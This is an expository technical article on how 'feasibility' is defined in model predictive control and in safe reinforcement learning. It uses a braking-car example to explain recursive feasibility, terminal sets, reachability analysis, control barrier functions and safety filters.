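# Feasible Regions of Learned Policies and of Optimal-Control Problems

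## States, constraints, policies and lasting safety

In control engineering and in safe reinforcement learning, a feasible region is a set of starting states from which a controlled system can stay within its limits. A limit might be a minimum gap to the vehicle ahead or a maximum motor temperature. Engineers want to know the region before they switch on a controller, because a system that starts outside it will eventually break a limit, even if nothing looks wrong at the start. But researchers in the two fields use "feasible" to mean different things, which are hard to tell apart without a few definitions.

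### The parts of an optimal-control problem

A *state*, x, is a list of numbers that describes the system at one moment in enough detail that knowing its past would not help predict what happens next. An *action*, u, is what the controller sets at that moment. The *dynamics*, f, turn a state and an action into the next state: x(t+1) = f(x(t), u(t)). Most of the theory assumes that f is deterministic, so the same action in the same state always has the same result. A *policy*, π, is a rule that gives an action for every state. When f is deterministic, the policy and the starting state determine every later state and action.

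Two more functions express what the designer wants. The *reward*, r(x, u), scores each step. The *constraint function*, h(x), is zero or negative when a state is acceptable and positive when it is not. Higher rewards later can make up for a low reward now, but nothing can make up for violating a constraint of this kind.

An *optimal-control problem* puts the parts together. In the form that Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *The Feasibility Theory of Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, give it, the task is to find the policy that maximises

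r(x(0), u(0)) + γ r(x(1), u(1)) + γ² r(x(2), u(2)) + …

subject to the dynamics and to h(x(t)) ≤ 0 for t = 0, 1, 2 and so on without end. The discount factor γ, a number above 0 and at most 1, sets how much later rewards count. The constraint is the awkward part, since it amounts to infinitely many inequalities. Designers therefore usually solve a substitute problem, with a finite design constraint of their own in place of the real one.

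### Two ways of arriving at an action

Model predictive control (MPC) solves a new optimal-control problem at every time step. As Fink (2021) describes in *Implementation of Linear Model Predictive Control*, the controller measures the current state and uses a model to predict the next N steps, where N is the *horizon*. It then searches for the input sequence with the lowest cost (a reward with the sign reversed) among those that keep every predicted state and input within bounds. It applies the first input, discards the rest, and repeats the process from the next measured state. Every input it applies is therefore the first step of a solution, so when no sequence meets the constraints, the controller has no input to apply.

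Reinforcement learning (RL) searches for the policy itself, usually a neural network, by adjusting the network's parameters over many simulated or real trials. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (Lee, 2026) traces RL and model predictive control (MPC) to the same mathematics of optimisation, dynamical systems and value functions. According to *Rollout Then Optimize* (2025), MPC repeatedly solves finite-horizon problems while the system runs, whereas RL moves most of the computation to an earlier training phase, after which evaluating the policy takes little computation.

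That saving affects safety, because a trained network maps a state to an action without checking whether the action solves any problem. RL aims to solve an optimal-control problem, but as Yang and colleagues point out, it has the optimal solution only once training converges, and a policy from early in training may violate the problem's constraints. Such a policy still produces an action for every state, including states from which no action helps. The survey *Synthesis of Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists safety among RL's difficulties and credits MPC with guaranteed constraint satisfaction, but only relative to a particular model of the environment, so the guarantee does not hold if the model is wrong.

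### A car braking before an obstacle

The tutorial by Yang and colleagues illustrates its concepts on a car approaching a stationary obstacle, and Hao, Liu and Xu (2026), in *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees*, use the same equations. The state is a pair, the distance d to the obstacle in metres and the speed v in metres per second. Time advances in steps of 0.1 s:

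- new distance = d − 0.1v
- new speed = v + 0.1a

The action a is the acceleration, which lies between −10 m/s² (full braking) and 0 (coasting), so the car cannot speed up. Once it stops, it remains stopped. The constraint is that d never falls below 0, so h = −d in the notation above.

The tutorial's reward is −a², a penalty on braking effort. Without the constraint, a car that never brakes would score best, since coasting earns zero, the maximum reward. Even with the constraint, gentle braking scores better than hard braking. Stopping from 10 m/s at full force takes ten steps and incurs a total penalty of 10 × 100 = 1,000 before discounting, while stopping at half force takes twenty steps and incurs 20 × 25 = 500. But gentle braking also needs more road, so performance and safety start to conflict.

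The equation for distance also does not contain a, so braking changes the speed at the next step and the distance only one step after that. A car 0.1 m from the obstacle and moving at 3 m/s will be at a distance of −0.2 m after the next step, however hard it brakes.

If the car is travelling at 10 m/s and brakes as hard as it can, it slows by 1 m/s in each step. It covers 1.0 m in the first step, 0.9 m in the second, and so on down to 0.1 m in the tenth, for a total of 0.1 × (10 + 9 + … + 1) = 5.5 m. The table shows two cars that brake this way, one from 5.5 m and the other from 5.0 m.

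| Step | Speed (m/s) | Distance, starting at 5.5 m | Distance, starting at 5.0 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 5.5 | 5.0 |
| 1 | 9 | 4.5 | 4.0 |
| 2 | 8 | 3.6 | 3.1 |
| 3 | 7 | 2.8 | 2.3 |
| 4 | 6 | 2.1 | 1.6 |
| 5 | 5 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| 6 | 4 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| 7 | 3 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| 8 | 2 | 0.3 | −0.2 |
| 9 | 1 | 0.1 | −0.4 |
| 10 | 0 | 0.0 | −0.5 |

The first car comes to rest touching the obstacle, which the constraint just allows. The second hits it during the eighth step, still moving at 3 m/s, so the rows after that don't describe real motion. Although the second car started 5 m clear of the obstacle, no policy could have prevented the crash, because full braking already gives the lowest possible speed at every step and therefore the shortest distance covered.

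The same sum gives the limit at other speeds. For a whole number v, it is 0.05 × v × (v + 1) metres, which gives 1.5 m at 5 m/s, 5.5 m at 10 m/s and 21 m at 20 m/s. The formula for continuous braking, v²/20, gives slightly shorter distances, such as 5.0 m at 10 m/s. Yang and colleagues use the continuous formula for their feasibility function on this task, although their simulated car moves in 0.1 s steps and holds its speed through each one. The correct limit for this stepped model at 10 m/s is 5.5 m, so the second car crashes, although by the continuous formula it would stop exactly at the obstacle.

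### Safe now and safe forever

The car at 5.0 m satisfies its constraint at the start and at each of the next seven steps, so a check on the present state alone would pass it all eight times. More generally, Derajić (2026) observes in *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* that a robot may still have space between itself and an obstacle yet be unable to avoid it, because of its speed, its orientation or the obstacle's movement. For this reason, *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) requires any meaningful definition of safety to cover all future time, under a particular control law and with the system's actual dynamics and actuator limits.

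The *largest safe set*, X\*, is the set of states from which at least one policy satisfies the real constraint forever. Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Feasible Policy Iteration for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, call it the maximum feasible region, and control theorists often call it the viability kernel. For the braking car, it contains every state whose distance is at least the full-braking distance for its speed. Hao and colleagues traced its boundary by simulating maximum braking from a dense grid of states. Few systems have such an obvious safest policy. For the others, engineers use reachability analysis, which computes the set from the dynamics. Several papers, including the one by Hao and colleagues, use "safe set" for the states that satisfy the constraint at this moment, which is a much larger set that includes the car at 5.0 m.

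X\* depends on the car, the road and the constraint, but not on any particular policy. The *feasible region of a policy*, written X(π), is the set of states from which that policy satisfies the real constraint forever. Take a policy that always brakes at 5 m/s². From 10 m/s it needs 0.1 × (10 + 9.5 + … + 0.5) = 10.5 m to stop. A car moving at that speed 8 m from the obstacle is inside X\*, since full braking would stop it with 2.5 m to spare, but it is outside the feasible region of the gentler policy, which would hit the obstacle. X(π) is always contained in X\*, because X\* includes every state that some policy can keep safe. In the 2023 paper, Yang and colleagues describe X(π) as the policy's safe working area. They require this area to fill X\* and, among the policies that meet this requirement, seek the one with the highest reward.

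Trained policies can fall short of X\*, even on a task this simple. Hao and colleagues trained policies with five RL methods on the braking task and started each policy from the same 15 states. After 1,600 updates, two policies met the stopping condition from all 15 states, and the other three each failed from at least one. The two successful policies show that all 15 states belong to X\*, so the other three failed from states where success was possible. However, 15 states are too few to show where the edge of a policy's feasible region lies, even if the policy succeeds from all of them.

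### Invariant sets

It is hard to check directly that a system will stay safe forever, so both control theorists and RL researchers use a set of states that the system does not leave.

A set is *forward-invariant* under a policy if a system that starts in the set stays there as long as it follows the policy. The feasible region X(π) of a policy π is always forward-invariant. If a trajectory satisfies the constraint at every step from now on, it also does so from the next step on, so the next state is in X(π) too. Hao and colleagues prove this result for deterministic policies. Conversely, any forward-invariant set that contains only acceptable states lies within X(π), because a system that starts in the set never leaves it and so never breaks the constraint.

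A set is *control-invariant* if every state in it has some action that keeps the next state in the set. This definition does not depend on a given policy. X\* is control-invariant, and *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* defines the viability kernel as the largest control-invariant set within the constraint. The set of all parked cars (v = 0, d at least 0) is a smaller control-invariant set, though not a very useful one. The set of all states with d at least 0 is not control-invariant, because a car 0.5 m from the obstacle at 10 m/s will be half a metre past it at the next step under any action.

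A car 6 m away and travelling at 10 m/s shows the difference between the two kinds of invariance. It is inside X\*. If it brakes fully for one step, it will be 5 m away at 9 m/s, where the limit is 4.5 m, so it remains inside. If it coasts for that step, it will be 5 m away at 10 m/s, which is the doomed car in the table. X\* is control-invariant because every state in it has an action that keeps the car inside, but it is not forward-invariant under a policy that coasts here.

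If every state in a set satisfies the constraint and has an action that keeps the system in the set, a controller can keep choosing such actions and satisfy the constraint indefinitely. Checking one step from each state is therefore enough to establish safety over an infinite horizon. Control invariance alone is not enough, because the set of all states is also control-invariant, and it includes states that violate the constraint, such as those in which a car has crashed.

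### What the word "feasible" describes

In MPC, "feasible" usually describes the optimisation problem. Fink calls the method feasible from an initial state if the problem posed there has a solution. Suppose an MPC controller for the car uses a horizon of seven steps and requires only that d stay at or above 0 within it. If the car starts at 5.0 m and 10 m/s, full braking solves the problem and leaves 0.1 m at the seventh step. The problem is therefore feasible, but the state is not feasible as Yang and colleagues (2023) define the term, because no policy can keep it safe forever.

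RL papers often call policies feasible, but they use different standards. *Reachability Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2022) counts a policy as feasible if its feasible set is not empty, and Hao and colleagues do the same. By that standard, a driving policy that never brakes is feasible because it is safe in a parked car. *Feasible Actor-Critic* (2021) uses a much stricter standard, under which a policy must be safe from every initial state that any policy could make safe. The policy that never brakes fails this test if the initial states include a moving car that could have avoided a crash by braking. But that paper also measures safety differently, by whether the expected total of a cost signal satisfies a limit. If the limit is above zero, a state can count as safe even though violations sometimes follow from it.

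Some of this is just loose terminology, but the differences affect what engineers can conclude from a feasibility check. With the car at 5.0 m, the problem is feasible even though the state is infeasible, and a policy that never brakes may count as feasible in one paper and not in another. What an engineer has established when a controller passes the check therefore depends on whether "feasible" describes the problem, the state or the policy.

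## The view that feasibility belongs to the optimisation problem

An MPC controller applies only the first action of a solution to its optimal-control problem, so if the model is accurate, the next state satisfies the constraint. If engineers can prove that the problem will always have a solution, they have therefore proved that the system will never break its constraint. They need not analyse the policy separately, because the policy is whatever the solver returns.

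This view of safety is attractive because a proof about the optimisation problem may need neither a simple formula for the MPC policy, which rarely exists when the system is nonlinear, nor the largest safe set X\*, which is hard to compute. Some of these proofs also hold for every reward function, so engineers can retune the controller for comfort or energy use and keep the guarantee. When something does go wrong, the solver at least reports that it found no solution.

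But the argument depends on the problem having a solution at every future step, and having one now does not imply having one later.

### How far ahead the problem looks

Suppose the car is travelling at 10 m/s and the design constraint requires d to stay at or above 0 over the next N steps. Under full braking, the car covers 1.9 m in two steps, 4.0 m in five and 5.5 m in ten, when it stops. These are therefore the shortest distances from which the problem has a solution for horizons of two, five and ten steps. With a two-step horizon, the problem has a solution between 1.9 m and 5.5 m, even though a crash is already certain there. With a five-step horizon, the same is true between 4.0 m and 5.5 m.

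A controller with a short horizon also steers the car into these states. For example, suppose a car is 6 m from the obstacle at 10 m/s, which is inside X\*, and has a two-step controller that penalises braking. Coasting for two steps covers only 2 m and incurs no penalty, so the controller coasts at 6, 5, 4, 3 and 2 m. At 1 m the problem has no solution, because the car will cover at least 1.9 m in the next two steps. The solver reports this half a second after the start, but a collision was already unavoidable at 5 m, after a tenth of a second. A five-step controller does little better. It coasts at 6 m and 5 m, brakes fully at 4 m, and finds no solution at 3 m and 9 m/s.

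Yang and colleagues plotted this kind of failure for an MPC controller with a five-step horizon. The car departed from the plans made two and three steps into the run because those plans did not account for anything beyond the horizon. It followed the next two plans only because it was already braking as hard as it could and could no longer avoid the crash.

Ten steps are enough for this car at speeds up to 10 m/s but not at 20 m/s, because the car needs 21 m to stop and ten steps of full braking cover only 15.5 m. Lunardi, La Rocca and colleagues (2023) point out in *Receding-Constraint Model Predictive Control using a Learned Approximate Control-Invariant Set* that a long enough horizon guarantees the problem stays solvable. They add that engineers generally don't know how long that horizon is, and that it may be too long to compute with in real time.

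### Recursive feasibility and terminal sets

The short-horizon controllers lack *recursive feasibility*, sometimes called *persistent feasibility*. A problem has this property if, whenever it is solvable and the controller applies the first action of its solution, it is solvable again at the next state. By induction, it then remains solvable forever. Yang and colleagues state the same condition in terms of sets. The set of states from which the problem is solvable must equal its largest subset that the system never leaves under the optimal MPC controller.

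The usual way to obtain recursive feasibility is to add a condition on the last predicted state. It must lie in a *terminal set*, which the engineer chooses in advance and which must be control-invariant and contain only acceptable states. Fink gives the standard proof:

1. At the current state, the solver finds N actions. They take the system through acceptable states and end in the terminal set.
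2. The controller applies the first action. If the model is exact, the system arrives at the first predicted state.
3. The remaining N − 1 actions still work from there, because they lead through the same states as before to the same end point. The new problem needs N actions, so one is missing.
4. The old end point lies in a control-invariant set, so some permitted action keeps the system in that set. Adding this action completes the sequence.
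5. The completed sequence satisfies every constraint of the new problem, which therefore has a solution.

The solver may go on to find something better, but the shifted sequence shows that there is always something to find.

The simplest terminal set for the car is the set of states in which it is at rest. If the car must be at rest after ten steps, the only solution from 5.5 m and 10 m/s is to brake fully at every step. After one step, the car is at 4.5 m and 9 m/s. Braking fully for the remaining nine steps and then standing still for one solves the new ten-step problem.

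This terminal set is more restrictive when the horizon is shorter. In five steps the car can slow by at most 5 m/s, so the problem has no solution if it starts any faster, even with a kilometre of clear road ahead. Lunardi and colleagues warn that an equilibrium terminal set can drastically shrink the region from which the controller works. A larger terminal set restores part of the region. If the car has to end the five steps at no more than 5 m/s and with enough room left to stop, the problem is solvable from 5.5 m at 10 m/s, as it should be. Fink notes that when the terminal set is the largest invariant set, the problem is solvable from exactly that set, whatever the horizon.

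| Design constraint | Shortest distance at 10 m/s with a solution |
|---|---|
| d ≥ 0 for 2 steps | 1.9 m |
| d ≥ 0 for 5 steps | 4.0 m |
| d ≥ 0 for 10 steps | 5.5 m |
| d ≥ 0 for 5 steps, ending at rest | none |
| d ≥ 0 for 10 steps, ending at rest | 5.5 m |
| d ≥ 0 for 5 steps, ending at 5 m/s or less with room to stop | 5.5 m |

A good terminal set makes a long horizon unnecessary, but for nonlinear systems the computed set is usually an approximation. If it is not exactly control-invariant, step 4 of the proof fails. Engineers often respond by turning the terminal condition into a heavy penalty, which keeps the problem solvable, but Lunardi and colleagues object that the state can then leave the set and later violate a constraint.

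They propose to move the condition along the horizon instead. If the plan passes through the approximate set r steps ahead, that point is r − 1 steps ahead at the next time step, and the controller can require the new plan to pass through the set there. A penalty also favours new plans that end in the set, and such a plan restarts the count. The problem stays solvable if the penalty is large enough and the system can always either remain in the set or leave it and return within N steps. This requirement is weaker than control invariance, but they concede that they cannot guarantee it in practice either. They therefore add an emergency stop, which a second processor plans while the controller follows its last valid solution. The stop is safe if the system can come to rest from every state in the approximate set and the processor finishes planning in time. On a simulated robot arm, the scheme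 led to fewer constraint violations than existing approaches.

### What the applied action has to satisfy

The shifting proof holds for any sequence that satisfies the constraints, even if it is not optimal. This matters because, in practice, a solver often has to stop early and return its current sequence.

Yang and colleagues trace the corresponding notion, *strong feasibility*, to work by Gondhalekar and colleagues in 2009 and by Gondhalekar and Jones in 2011. A problem is strongly feasible if, from every state where it is solvable, the system stays among such states under any feasible solution, even a suboptimal one. The ten-step problem without a terminal condition is not strongly feasible. Suppose the car is 6.4 m from the obstacle at 10 m/s. The solution with the smallest total braking penalty starts with full braking, which leaves the car 5.4 m away at 9 m/s, where it needs only 4.5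 m to stop. Another solution coasts for one step and then brakes fully for nine. It satisfies the constraint because it covers exactly 6.4 m in ten steps. However, its first action leaves the car 5.4 m away and still at 10 m/s, where it needs 5.5 m to stop. A controller that applies the best solution is therefore safe here, but may not be if it applies the first solution it finds instead.

Adding a control-invariant terminal set removes the difference in the standard setting, but not in every variant of MPC. Some controllers save computation by holding the input constant over blocks of several steps, and the shifted sequence may then no longer fit the block pattern. Gondhalekar and colleagues (2009) dealt with this case by placing the invariance condition on an earlier predicted state instead of the last one.

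Scokaert, Mayne and Rawlings built a control method on the same observation in 1999, in a paper subtitled "feasibility implies stability". In their method, *suboptimal MPC*, safety requires only that the applied action be the first action of a feasible sequence. For the system also to settle at its target, the cost of the chosen sequences must keep falling. Under the usual conditions on the terminal cost, the shifted sequence has a lower cost than the old one, by at least the cost of the step just taken. The controller can therefore use any new feasible sequence whose cost is no higher than that of the shifted one, and otherwise fall back on the shifted one.

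Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2019), in *Parallel Explicit Tube Model Predictive Control*, require even less of the plan. They split the horizon into small problems that a computer can solve in parallel, and stop after a fixed number of iterations. The pieces of the resulting plan may not join up, so the plan may not be a valid trajectory. But the first piece includes a constraint that the next state must be acceptable under every disturbance within a known bound. They argue that this is enough for recursive feasibility, provided that the set of acceptable states is control-invariant under those disturbances. For the braking car, the guarantee would depend mostly on that assumption. The set of states with d at least 0 is not control-invariant, so an engineer would first have to replace it with X\* or a smaller invariant set.

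Löfberg's 2012 test is for controllers that engineers have already designed, perhaps without a terminal set. It searches for a counterexample, which is a state where the problem has a solution but the optimal first action leads to a state where it has none. For the five-step controller above, 4 m at 10 m/s is such a state. If the search establishes that no counterexample exists, the controller is recursively feasible. Löfberg developed the test for linear MPC. Because it concerns the optimal action, a certificate does not automatically cover a solver that stops early.

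### When a neural network replaces the solver

All these results assume that the applied action comes from some solution, or at least from a calculation that enforces the constraint on the next state. This assumption fails when engineers replace the solver with a neural network, which they often want to do because solving a nonlinear problem at every step can be too slow. They solve the problem offline for many states and train the network to reproduce the solutions. According to *Imitation Learning of MPC with Neural Networks* (2025), the network generally cannot reproduce them perfectly.

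Even a very small approximation error can make the MPC problem infeasible. At 5.5 m and 10 m/s, the MPC controller with a sound terminal set brakes at 10 m/s². Suppose a network trained on its decisions brakes at 9.9 m/s² instead, an error of 1%. The car is then at 4.5 m and 9.01 m/s and needs 4.51 m to stop, so the MPC problem has no solution. The same error at 8 m would have been harmless, so a network's average error is a poor measure of its safety. *Stability Certification for Approximate Nonlinear Model Predictive Control* (Wang, Margellos and Cannon, 2026) makes the more general point that small approximation errors alone do not guarantee that a controller satisfies its constraints.

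They correct the network's sequence by solving a series of convex optimisation problems, which are much easier than the original one. Under certain local assumptions, the corrected sequence approaches feasibility. Their theorem on the behaviour of the whole system follows the shifting proof, but it requires a feasible sequence at every state in the region and a limit on how much worse than optimal each sequence is. They can establish this limit only for a high proportion of sampled states, which they acknowledge does not by itself satisfy the theorem.

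#### Designing the problem to tolerate the network's error

Another option is to give the original MPC problem enough margin to absorb the error. Alsmeier, Pfefferkorn and Findeisen (2026), in *Certified Neural Approximation of Robust Nonlinear Model Predictive Control*, treat the difference between the network's action and the MPC action as a disturbance of size at most ε. If the next state changes by at most L_u per unit change in the action and by at most L_x per unit change in the current state, then after n steps the real state can differ from the prediction by at most

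L_u ε (1 + L_x + L_x² + … + L_x^(n−1)).

They tighten the constraints by this amount at each predicted step. A network that satisfies the bound ε then inherits recursive feasibility from the tightened problem.

To show that the network respects the bound, they measure its largest error at the training states and use known limits on how fast the network's action and the MPC action can change from one state to another. If the training states lie close enough together, the error therefore stays below ε everywhere. In their main example, a simulated chemical reactor with four state variables, this required a training state within about 0.006 of every state in the region, which meant solving 6.4 million MPC problems. The network violated no constraint in 100 simulated runs of 160 steps each, and it took 0.59 ms per decision on average, compared with 20.73 ms for the solver.

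The word "certified" needs qualification. The bound on how fast the network's action changes comes from its weights and is reliable, but the corresponding number for the MPC law is an estimate from 10,000 sampled states, and the true maximum could be higher. The theorem also requires each state to have a nearby training state in the same region of smooth behaviour, which dense sampling alone doesn't ensure. The number of samples grows exponentially with the number of state variables, so four variables may already be close to the method's practical limit.

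The margin also shrinks the feasible region. In a second example, with a drone moving vertically and a 30-step horizon, tightening the constraints late in the horizon removed about 31% of the permitted altitude range and 37% of the velocity range. Yu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the NMPC with Stability Guarantees*, also tighten the constraints to allow for a maximum error fixed in advance. They alternate between training and checking until the network meets this limit, though only in a probabilistic sense.

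#### Keeping a calculation in the loop

In *Safe-by-Design*, Olucak, de Oliveira and Cunis (2025) use no network. They shrink the prediction horizon to an instant, which for many systems leaves a small convex problem that a modest computer can solve quickly. The problem stays solvable if a set and a cost function computed in advance satisfy a terminal condition like the one in ordinary MPC. The guarantee holds because the controller still solves a problem at every moment, but the hard part is now finding the set and the cost function.

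Other work keeps the network and adds a check. *A safety governor for learning explicit MPC controllers from data* (2025) describes a component meant to keep a learned controller safe even when its approximation errors are large. *Topological Feasibility Guarantees for Differentiable Predictive Control* (2026) argues that such checks are avoidable. Its method analyses the structure of the feasible actions in advance and builds the policy so that it can produce only feasible actions. If this works for a broad class of systems, it would remove much of the objection to learned approximations, but it would still require a proof about the policy, which the MPC view was supposed to make unnecessary.

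*Safe Approximate Nonlinear Model Predictive Control Without Expert Demonstrations* (Clement, Farsang and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest evidence on checking a network's output before applying it. The network outputs a whole sequence of actions, and a filter, which builds on one by Hose and colleagues, simulates the sequence with the model. If the sequence satisfies every constraint and its cost is at most slightly higher than that of the shifted previous sequence, the controller applies its first action. Otherwise the controller continues with the shifted sequence. This is suboptimal MPC with a network in place of the solver, and its safety proof uses the same shifting argument. The proof assumes an exact model, a valid terminal set and a feasible sequence at the start.

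They tested the method in simulation on a quadcopter, a chain of masses, a vehicle among obstacles and a robot arm, with 3,000 episodes for each trained policy. No filtered controller violated a constraint. The filter let through 97.2–99.1% of the network's sequences, and the average cost was within 0.3% of that of full MPC. However, the simulated systems matched the model exactly, and for the quadcopter and the chain of masses they checked the terminal set only at sampled states. Following only the initial MPC plan and its shifted versions was also safe, with an average cost at most 1.6% above that of MPC, so in these tests the network contributed little unless the initial plan was poor. With a poor initial plan on the robot arm, for example, it reduced the average excess cost from 71% to 5%.

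The proof holds for any network, even an untrained one, because the filter can always fall back on the shifted sequence. It therefore does not show from which states the network would be safe on its own. Without the filter, the learned policies violated constraints in 0.6–7.0% of episodes, although every episode started from a state where the MPC problem had a solution.

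## The view that feasibility belongs to the state

The car at 5 m and 10 m/s crashes whether an MPC controller, a neural network or a person is driving. Researchers in viability theory (the study of when a system can remain within constraints), reachability analysis and safety filtering therefore treat feasibility as a property of the state. They propose computing the largest safe set X\* once, from the dynamics and the constraint, and then letting any policy act freely as long as it keeps the system in that set.

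If this works, engineers don't need to keep an optimisation problem solvable or prove anything about a neural network. They can also retrain the policy for a new task without repeating the safety analysis.

Yang and colleagues give a theoretical reason to start from X\* by proving that no choice of design constraint can improve on it. Any region in which a designer's problem stays solvable forever lies inside X\*, and together these regions make up X\*. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves a related lemma for systems with random dynamics: no policy that stays fixed over time can be safe forever with probability 1 from a state outside X\*. In this setting, an action counts as safe only if every possible next state lies in X\*.

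The proof is by contradiction. Suppose some policy is certain to be safe from a state outside X\*. The states from which it is certain to be safe form an invariant set, and adding them to X\* would give a larger control-invariant set of acceptable states, but X\* is already the largest such set. The lemma does not imply that failure is certain outside X\*, because a system with random dynamics could start there and still have a 99.9% chance of staying safe.

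### Computing the largest safe set

The most direct method starts with too many states and removes the bad ones:

1. Take all the states that satisfy the constraint now, and call this set S₀.
2. Remove every state from which no action leads back into S₀. The remaining states form S₁.
3. Repeat the removal with S₁, because some of its states may have relied on states that are now gone.
4. Stop when a round removes nothing.

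At that point every remaining state has an action that keeps the system in the set, so the set is control-invariant. It is also the largest such set, because every state in X\* has an action that keeps the system in X\*, so the procedure never removes one. The procedure must end if there are finitely many states. It may not end if the states are continuous, but the sets still shrink towards X\* if the dynamics are continuous, the set of acceptable states is closed, and the set of actions is closed and bounded.

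For a car at 10 m/s, the first round removes all distances below 1.0 m. This limit rises in later rounds, reaches 5.5 m in the tenth, and then stays there. After k rounds, the limit is the same as for the MPC problem with a k-step horizon and no terminal set, because a state remains after k rounds exactly when some sequence of k actions satisfies the constraint throughout.

An engineer who stops the procedure early therefore has a set that still contains doomed states. Working outwards from a small control-invariant set, such as the parked cars, avoids this. In each round, the engineer adds the acceptable states that have an action leading into the current set. Every intermediate set is then control-invariant and safe to use, although after five rounds the set contains no car faster than 5 m/s.

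Reachability analysis gives each state a number instead of only keeping or removing it. The *optimal reachability function* F\*(x) is the highest value that h reaches from x onwards if the controller acts as well as possible. It satisfies

F\*(x) = max{ h(x), min over u of F\*(x′) }, where x′ = f(x, u).

The worst moment is either now or later, and the controller can only influence what happens later. X\* consists of the states where F\* is at most zero. (If a fixed policy's action replaces the minimum, the same equation describes the region of that policy.)

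Since h = −d for the car, F\* is the full-braking distance minus the actual distance. At 6 m and 10 m/s, this is 5.5 − 6 = −0.5. The equation gives the same value. Its present term, h, is −6. Full braking leads to 5 m and 9 m/s, where F\* is 4.5 − 5 = −0.5. Coasting leads to 5 m and 10 m/s, where F\* is +0.5. The minimum over the actions is −0.5, and the larger of −6 and −0.5 is −0.5.

To solve the equation, a computer starts with F = h and applies the right-hand side repeatedly. After k rounds, the states with F at most zero are exactly those in S_k. The starting point matters because the equation has other solutions. For example, any constant at least as large as every value of h satisfies it, but can't be used to tell which states are safe.

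#### The cost of a grid

The computer has to store F at a finite number of points, usually on a grid. Suppose the grid has 100 points along each dimension, each value takes 8 bytes, and the computer tries 10 actions at every point in each of 100 rounds. At a billion evaluations per second, the memory and time required are as follows.

| State variables | Grid points | Memory | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
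| 2 | 10⁴ | 80 kB | 0.01 s |
| 4 | 10⁸ | 0.8 GB | 100 s |
| 6 | 10¹² | 8 TB | 12 days |
| 10 | 10²⁰ | 800 million TB | 3 million years |

The braking car has two state variables, so its set takes almost no time to compute. A simple quadcopter model has ten. Faster computers and coarser grids help a little, but Oh and colleagues put the practical limit of the grid method at six continuous dimensions. Neural networks can approximate F\* in higher dimensions, but as Yang and colleagues point out, the approximations often come without formal guarantees, and methods that verify them tend to scale poorly too.

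### Control barrier functions

An engineer who cannot compute X\* can instead propose a smaller set and prove that it is control-invariant. A *control barrier function*, B, represents such a set as the states where B is at most zero. In the discrete-time definition that Yang and colleagues give, B must be positive wherever h is positive, and every state must have an action for which

B(x′) − B(x) ≤ −α(B(x)).

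Here α is a strictly increasing function with |α(z)| ≤ |z|. A common choice is α(z) = kz with k between 0 and 1, which turns the condition into B(x′) ≤ (1 − k)B(x). If B is zero or negative now, this condition keeps it zero or negative at the next step. The controller therefore remains safe forever if it satisfies this one inequality at each step.

The constraint function −d is not a suitable barrier function for the car, because the action has no effect on the next distance. One remedy is the *safety index*, which Liu and Tomizuka proposed in 2014 and which adds the constraint's rate of change. For the car, its simplest form is B = τv − d, a rule that the car must stay at least τ seconds away from the obstacle at its current speed. One step of full braking changes B by 0.1v − τ, so B cannot rise if τ is at least 0.1v. For speeds up to 10 m/s, a gap of one second is enough. (The definition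 requires the inequality everywhere, but for a car that starts inside the set it only has to hold there, as it does here.)

This set is valid but much smaller than X\*. At 10 m/s it begins at 10 m instead of 5.5 m, and at 5 m/s it begins at 5 m instead of 1.5 m. A car at 10 m and 10 m/s has to brake fully under this rule, although it could coast for another four steps and still stop in time.

Barrier functions usually have this weakness because the definition provides a way to check a set the engineer has already chosen, but no way to find the largest one. Yang and colleagues note that engineers who want a barrier function to cover all of X\* typically need reachability analysis. F\* itself satisfies the inequality throughout X\*, because the best action never increases it. A barrier function can therefore represent the largest safe set, but an engineer who has F\* has already found that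 set.

The value of k can also restrict the policy unnecessarily, even when the set is right. For example, if F\* is the barrier function with k = 0.1, and the car is at 8 m and 10 m/s, F\* is −2.5. The next value must be at most −2.25, so the car has to brake at 7.5 m/s² or harder. With k = 1, it may coast, which is safe for one more step.

Yun, Li and Azizan (2026), in *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning*, measured in simulation how much these restrictions worsen path tracking. Two vehicles had to follow paths that deliberately left the permitted region. A barrier-function filter and their own method both kept a unicycle (a simple model of a steered vehicle) in its lane in every episode, but the typical lateral error was 1.75 m with the filter and 0.53 m with their method. Both methods were also always safe on a quadcopter flying a loop under a ceiling, with position errors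 of 3.71 m for the filter and 0.59 m for their method. The quadcopter's barrier condition acted only on thrust, so the filter could not use the vehicle's rotation to avoid the ceiling. This explanation is consistent with the theory, although Yun and colleagues tuned the competing methods themselves, which could have affected the size of the difference.

### Filtering a policy's actions

A safety filter puts a safe set to use while a policy is running. At every step:

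1. The policy proposes an action.
2. The filter predicts the next state, or all the possible next states if the dynamics are random.
3. If they all lie in the safe set, the filter passes the action on unchanged.
4. If not, the filter substitutes an action that keeps the system in the set. There is always one, because the set is control-invariant.

Suppose a policy always coasts and the car starts at 8 m and 10 m/s. With X\* as its safe set, the filter lets the car coast at 8 m and at 7 m. At 6 m, coasting would lead to the doomed state at 5 m, so the filter has to brake at 5 m/s² or harder. If it brakes at exactly 5 m/s², the car is then 5 m away at 9.5 m/s and needs exactly 5 m to stop, so the filter must brake fully from then on.

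Oh and colleagues call a filter *perfect* if it outputs only safe actions, as defined by X\*, and never changes an action already safe. They use this definition to dispute the common belief that filtering hinders learning and limits the performance a policy can reach. In their analysis, the filter is part of the environment. The RL algorithm proposes an action, the environment carries out the filtered version, and the algorithm learns from the result.

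Their theorem about training with a perfect filter has three parts. The system never leaves X\* during training, whatever actions the algorithm proposes. An algorithm that converges in ordinary environments also converges in the filtered one, provided its other conditions, such as sufficient exploration, still hold. If the trained policy comes within ε of the best return in the filtered environment, then the policy and filter together come within ε of the best return any always-safe policy could achieve.

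The last claim holds because the actions that a perfect filter can output in a state are exactly the safe actions, so choosing the best proposal is the same as choosing the best safe action. The filtered problem and the original constrained problem therefore have the same recursive equation for the best achievable return, and with discounted rewards that equation has only one solution.

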